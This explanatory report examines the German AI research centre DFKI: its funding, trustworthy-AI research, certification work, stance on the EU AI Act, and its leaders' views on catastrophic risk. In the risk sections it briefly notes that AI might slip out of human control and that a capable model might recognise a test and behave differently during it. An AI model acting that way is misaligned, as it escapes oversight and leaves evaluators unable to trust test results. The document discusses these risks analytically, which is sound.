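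The seven years of support announced in December 2022 run until about the end of 2029, so the federal budgets for 2026 and 2027 fall within that period. The money is likely but not guaranteed, because the Bundestag decides every year how much the ministry can spend on research programmes, and a promise of "up to" 11 million euros allows the ministry to pay less. Funding for the university centres is more secure, because the federal government and the states have committed to funding them permanently.

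DFKI also takes part in ministry programmes outside the AI strategy. DFKI's *Open6GHub+ launches* (2026) describes a national centre for 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, which the research ministry funds and which started work on 1 January 2026. The centre's task is to bring research results into products and technical standards, which suits DFKI's experience with industry. DFKI also coordinated the centre's predecessor project.

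The ministry's newest AI funding suits DFKI less well. BMFTR's *New Funding Strengthens the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced grants for new AI methods and machine learning models, and made clear that applications were not the focus. DFKI does some basic research, especially since it opened its machine learning laboratory in Darmstadt in 2022. But its competitors for such grants include the five university centres, which can prepare their proposals with staff paid from permanent budgets.

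## What DFKI and its leaders say about trustworthy AI

DFKI researches trustworthy AI and also uses it as its main public argument for European AI. In the Lobbyregister, DFKI says it wants to put reliable and trustworthy AI from Germany and Europe at the front of international competition.

DFKI uses the term "trustworthy AI" for systems whose behaviour people can check and rely on. *ToCertain*, DFKI's description of a research project in Saarbrücken, defines trusted AI as AI with guarantees about how it functions, so that people can use it even in critical applications. DFKI usually adds that a system should be robust, fair and understandable, and that users should be able to correct it. The European Commission's expert group on AI published a similar list in April 2019. Philipp Slusallek, who directs DFKI's Saarbrücken site, was one of the group's 52 members.

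DFKI's work on trustworthy AI is mostly about problems like a hospital program that misses tumours in some groups of patients. Reinhard Heil, a technology assessment researcher, describes a separate worry in an interview with the science-fiction author Karl von Wendt, which is that AI might get out of human control and endanger humanity's existence or permanently restrict its potential. A system much more capable than the hospital program might pass every test of accuracy and fairness and still pursue a goal its developers never intended.

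### Adding rules to learned models

DFKI argues that AI becomes easier to explain and more reliable when developers combine learned models with explicit rules and knowledge. Rolf Drechsler, who heads a DFKI research department in Bremen, explains the background in an interview with Wenke (2026), in *Erklärbare KI*. Early AI researchers wrote knowledge down as definitions, for example that a chair has four legs, a seat and a back. People could follow these systems easily, but the real world had too many exceptions. Neural networks handle exceptions better because they learn from huge amounts of data, but people can hardly retrace how the networks reach a decision.

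In DFKI's *AI Action Summit*, published around the Paris summit of February 2025, Krüger, Slusallek and their colleagues Andreas Dengel and Kristian Kersting use the term "neuro-explicit" for AI that combines a learned part with an explicit one. The learned part draws knowledge from large amounts of unstructured data, and the explicit part represents knowledge in a form that allows logical inference.

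For example, a learned model might read a patient's notes and suggest a drug, and a written rule might then block any drug the patient is allergic to. The program can show which rule blocked the suggestion, and engineers can prove that the rule always runs. But if the model misses the allergy in the notes, the rule will run without blocking the drug.

The four also argued that generative models have fundamental limits because they do not master deep symbolic generalisation. Such models have since become far better at mathematics, which seriously weakens this claim. Their case for checkable answers has held up well. When a model writes a formal proof, a separate program can verify every step, which is close to the division of labour they recommend.

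Wahlster had already said in an interview with Computerwoche (2015) that learning systems needed a component that could answer critical questions from the person responsible. If a system in a nuclear power station recommended an emergency shutdown, he said, the operator must be able to ask why and should not follow the advice if the explanation made no sense. He accepted that nobody could retrace in detail how a model had learned from terabytes of data, so the explanation only had to make the recommendation plausible.

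That is a weak requirement, because a plausible explanation can be wrong. Wahlster's rule also has a drawback, because an operator who fails to understand a correct warning would leave the reactor running.

### A walking robot and a study of arithmetic

The research ministry funded VeryHuman, a project in which DFKI worked on humanoid robots that walk safely. A humanoid must coordinate many joints and deal with changing surroundings. A purely learned controller might also require millions of practice movements, which would wear out the robot or hurt someone.

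DFKI's *Trustworthy AI* describes how the researchers used simulations to replace some of the missing training data and applied methods from control theory to build a simplified mathematical model of walking. They could then try to prove that movements in this model stay within safe limits. DFKI hopes the approach will one day lead to a certificate for humanoid robots, comparable to the seal of the TÜV, Germany's technical inspection bodies.

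DFKI claims that the method proves a robot will behave safely and stably in any situation. That goes too far, because such a proof covers only the situations in the model. If the real floor is more slippery than the model assumes, the proof no longer applies. DFKI also gives no figures in its description, such as how often the robot fell with and without the method.

DFKI lists *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) among the publications of the ToCertain project. In the paper, Tanja Bäumel and colleagues studied how language models do simple sums. They found separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. When they interfered with one group, they could change the digit at that position in the model's answer. They found such groups in models of different sizes, and both in models that read a number digit by digit and in those that read it as a single piece.

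So a learned model can contain something like an explicit procedure that nobody wrote into it, and researchers can find it. This is good evidence that parts of such models are explainable. But finding the procedure doesn't guarantee that the model will get the next sum right, and simple arithmetic is much easier to analyze than a medical diagnosis.

### Testing and certification

In the 2025 summit text, DFKI's four authors also call for independent, standardised testing and certification, especially for autonomous systems and medical diagnosis. They want the principles of trustworthy AI to become a binding standard in Europe and beyond.

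To certify a system, testers must turn general aims into measurable requirements. For non-discrimination, they might compare a program's error rates for men and women and limit how far they may differ. MISSION KI, an initiative of the then Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport, aims to do this. According to DFKI, the initiative is developing a platform that recommends ways to make a system more trustworthy during development, and another with technical tools for testing it. DFKI is building five medical applications with partners to try out the methods. It also runs a centre in Kaiserslautern with MISSION KI that advises companies and founders.

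DFKI doesn't break down the transport ministry's grants by project in the Lobbyregister, so it is unclear how much came from MISSION KI. Digital policy moved to a new ministry in May 2025.

CERTAIN, the Center for European Research in Trusted AI, concentrates on research into test methods. It is a consortium with outside partners but CERTAIN describes itself as legally part of DFKI. It opened in Saarbrücken on 19 September 2023, and its researchers work on four kinds of guarantee:

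- by design, when developers build reliability into a system from the start
- by tools, when testers examine it under different conditions
- by insight, when visualisation and analysis help people understand how it works
- by interaction, when human feedback shapes what it learns

Proofs, tests and visualisation offer very different levels of assurance. A proof can rule out an error if its assumptions hold, whereas a test can only find errors in the cases tried. Visualisation may help a user notice a mistake, but calling that a guarantee overstates what it does.

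CERTAIN (2025) is also developing training modules on the EU AI Act, covering risk management, transparency, fairness and robustness. The European Union's regional fund and Saarland finance the founding project, ToCertain. DFKI does not list the research ministry as a funder.

Wahlster headed the steering group for the German AI standardisation roadmap, which the standards bodies DIN and DKE drew up with the economics ministry. The first edition, published in November 2020, included a national programme for testing and certifying AI among its main recommendations. A second edition followed in December 2022. DFKI also belongs to DIN's information technology committee and to ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, and has access to laboratories that test against the standards.

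DFKI is also a member of the European Trustworthy AI Association, which helps companies build AI systems that meet the rules. The French research institute IRT SystemX and major industrial companies founded the association, according to IRT SystemX's *Trustworthy AI*. The non-profit started in 2025 with open-source guidelines and tools from the French programme Confiance.ai, according to b2match's *European Trustworthy AI Association*. The French government and large companies had paid for that programme. DFKI has not published what its membership costs.

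In 2021 DFKI used its own reserves to pay for ETAMI, a project on ethical and trustworthy AI. This was unusual, because DFKI needs those reserves for its contributions to grant-funded projects.

| Activity | Start or publication | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|
| VeryHuman | 2020 | Research ministry |
| AI standardisation roadmap | 2020 and 2022 | Economics ministry and standards bodies |
| ETAMI | In progress in 2021 | DFKI's reserves |
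| CERTAIN's founding project | 2023 | EU regional fund and Saarland |
| MISSION KI | Before May 2025 | Ministry for Digital and Transport |
| Tools of the European Trustworthy AI Association | 2025 | French government and companies |

The research ministry paid for research on walking robots, while most of the money for standards and certification came from elsewhere.

### The AI Act and its delay

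The EU AI Act of 2024 imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" uses, such as assessing job applications, exams and loans. In the 2025 summit text, Krüger, Slusallek and their co-authors supported the law. They described clear rules as a prerequisite for public acceptance and argued that neuro-explicit systems would help companies meet the Act's transparency requirements. But they warned that Europe's AI strategy "must not remain a mere regulatory project" and called for more investment.

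DFKI researches explainable systems, develops tests and prepares training on the AI Act, so strict rules create demand for its work. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but DFKI is not a neutral judge of how much testing companies need.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 (Euronews, 2025). The amendment came into force in July 2026, with a later date of August 2028 for some systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The delay helps DFKI by giving standards bodies more time to finish the standards that tests depend on, but hurts it by giving companies less reason to pay for tests soon.

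Krüger, Wahlster and Slusallek do not seem to have taken a prominent position on the delay. In June 2026 DFKI declared in the Lobbyregister that it was not lobbying for or against any specific law.

### European models and European chips

All three want Europe to develop its own AI, but they emphasise different things. Slusallek co-founded CLAIRE, a European network of AI laboratories, in 2018, and has long argued for joint European research. DFKI's *2nd Trusted AI Day sends a strong signal for trustworthy artificial intelligence* reports that he called trust the "key currency" for AI in Europe and linked CERTAIN's work to sovereign and competitive AI. Krüger more often talks about economic value. In 2015 Wahlster stressed German strengths in basic research and industrial applications, and warned of a bubble around machine learning.

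In the summit text, Krüger, Slusallek and their co-authors welcomed the EU's plan to mobilise 200 billion euros for AI, including very large computing centres. They predicted that political will, money and scientific excellence would make Europe a leader in trustworthy AI.

DFKI also helped build a European language model, Teuken-7B, as a partner in OpenGPT-X, a project funded by the economics ministry. The developers trained the model on all 24 official EU languages and released it in November 2024. With seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), it was far smaller than the leading American models.

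Europe still depends heavily on foreign technology. On 19 October 2026 the German government announced a cooperation with Nvidia, the American chip company. Glauner, Ommer and colleagues (2026), in *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität*, considered the cooperation sensible but no substitute for European hardware and software. They thought Europe had its best chance of catching up in specific applications. Focusing on these suits DFKI better than racing to build the largest general model, because the center has always worked closely with industry.

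### Catastrophic risk and the call for a pause

Wahlster most firmly rejected the idea that AI could become independent and threaten humanity, calling it science fiction in the 2015 interview with Computerwoche. He said machines lacked common sense and had not reached the level of a preschool child in everyday tasks. But he took other dangers seriously, saying that attackers could manipulate a complex system without anyone noticing immediately, that large programs almost always contained errors, and that criminals or terrorists could misuse AI.

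Wahlster's main argument rested on what AI could not do in 2015, so it has little bearing on today's systems. He also said that researchers wanted to assist people, not copy them, but systems do not always behave as their developers intend. His view may have changed since then.

Krüger has said little on the subject. When the broadcaster BR24 asked him whether AI was killing our future, he said no and pointed to its economic potential for Europe (Saarland University, 2025). That potential is real, but it doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is.

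Slusallek has focused on whether AI does what its designers want. When CERTAIN opened, he said that people could discuss the ethics of AI meaningfully only if they had guarantees that it works, according to DFKI's *CERTAIN* (2023). During a visit by two state ministers, Slusallek and other CERTAIN representatives argued that developers must build in human oversight from the start. This argument is closer to the concern about control than anything Krüger or Wahlster said in these interviews, but the visit was about AI in public services.

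In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. A day after someone shared the letter on a public mailing list, Rehm (2023), a principal researcher at DFKI in Berlin, replied that it was "nothing but hype". He recommended a critique by the linguist Emily Bender, who considered the letter a distraction from the harm companies were already doing with AI. Rehm was not speaking for DFKI's management, and none of the three leaders is known to have replied to the letter himself.

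Holger Hoos, who founded CLAIRE with Slusallek and the Norwegian researcher Morten Irgens, signed the letter. In the Humboldt Foundation's *Europe must invest in AI*, he said he wanted to use the pause to understand the weaknesses of current systems and work out what regulation they needed. He also wanted Europe to invest in AI immediately.

Other German-speaking researchers have put more weight on extreme risks. Mannino, Althaus and colleagues (2015) argued in *Künstliche Intelligenz* that people should take these risks very seriously even if they are unlikely, because a small chance of an enormous loss can matter more than a likely but limited one. In Deutschlandfunk's *Ohne internationale Regulierung wird es superintelligente Maschinen geben, glaubt ein KI-Forscher* (2026), Thilo Hagendorff of the University of Stuttgart supported slowing down AI development.

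Better testing and human oversight reduce both kinds of risk up to a point, as DFKI could argue, but its methods work best when testers know what a system is for. Testers can collect typical scans for a diagnostic program, but nobody can list all the tasks people will give a general-purpose model. A capable model might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to assess systemic risks, and the EU's code of practice counts loss of control among them. CERTAIN's four kinds of guarantee could in principle help with these assessments, but DFKI's published examples are mainly medical software and robots.

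### Metzinger's criticism of the term

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger sat on the Commission's expert group with Slusallek. When the group published its guidelines in April 2019, he attacked them in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. He called trustworthy AI a marketing story invented by industry and argued that only people, not machines, can be trustworthy. He also objected that the group had too many members from industry and very few ethicists. He had helped draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, but the group softened them in the final text.

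The criticism is uncomfortable for DFKI because companies own most of its shares and the center hopes that trust will help sell European AI. In DFKI's overview of its work, Paul Lukowicz, another department head, described transparency and ethical principles as a potential competitive advantage for Europe.

DFKI does not appear to have answered Metzinger directly. The nearest thing to a reply came in June 2025, when CERTAIN wrote that it "does not create labels, but real orientation" and wanted to base trust on verifiable criteria. Yet DFKI's *CERTAIN*, a description of the consortium, lists defining "AI trust labels" as a goal, and DFKI promoted the centre in 2023 partly by citing the need for seals of quality.

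A label is useful if the criteria are public, independent testers apply them and companies can fail. DFKI's idea of guarantees also avoids part of Metzinger's objection, because a guarantee is about what a machine does and doesn't require it to have a moral character. But guarantees don't address his red lines, because a weapon or a surveillance system can work exactly as intended and still be something that Europe should ban.

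### Before or after the ministry?

Wahlster demanded explainable AI in 2015, three years before the first federal AI strategy. DFKI was ahead of the research ministry's AI policy on this point, but the ministry may have got the idea elsewhere. DARPA, the American defence research agency, announced a large programme on explainable AI in 2016, and by 2018 researchers in many countries were working on it.

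DFKI's work on certification mostly came after political decisions. The government planned work on AI standards in its 2018 strategy, two years before the first roadmap. It announced new money for trustworthy AI and testing in December 2020, and the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before CERTAIN opened. But DFKI paid for ETAMI itself, and other funders paid for CERTAIN's founding project, so grants from the research ministry cannot have been the direct reason for either. Expected demand under the AI Act explains CERTAIN at least as well.

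DFKI's leaders have a mixed record of promoting European sovereignty before the government did. Slusallek helped launch CLAIRE several months before the 2018 strategy. Krüger's best-known recent statement, the summit text, came five months before the government adopted its High-Tech Agenda, but the EU and the German government had already been talking about technological independence for years.

DFKI's leaders and the government may differ most clearly over the AI Act, where the federal government as a whole matters more than the research ministry. In November 2025, Germany and France called for a one-year delay to the high-risk rules. Nine months earlier, Krüger and Slusallek had described clear rules as a precondition for public trust, but they had not said how soon those rules should apply.
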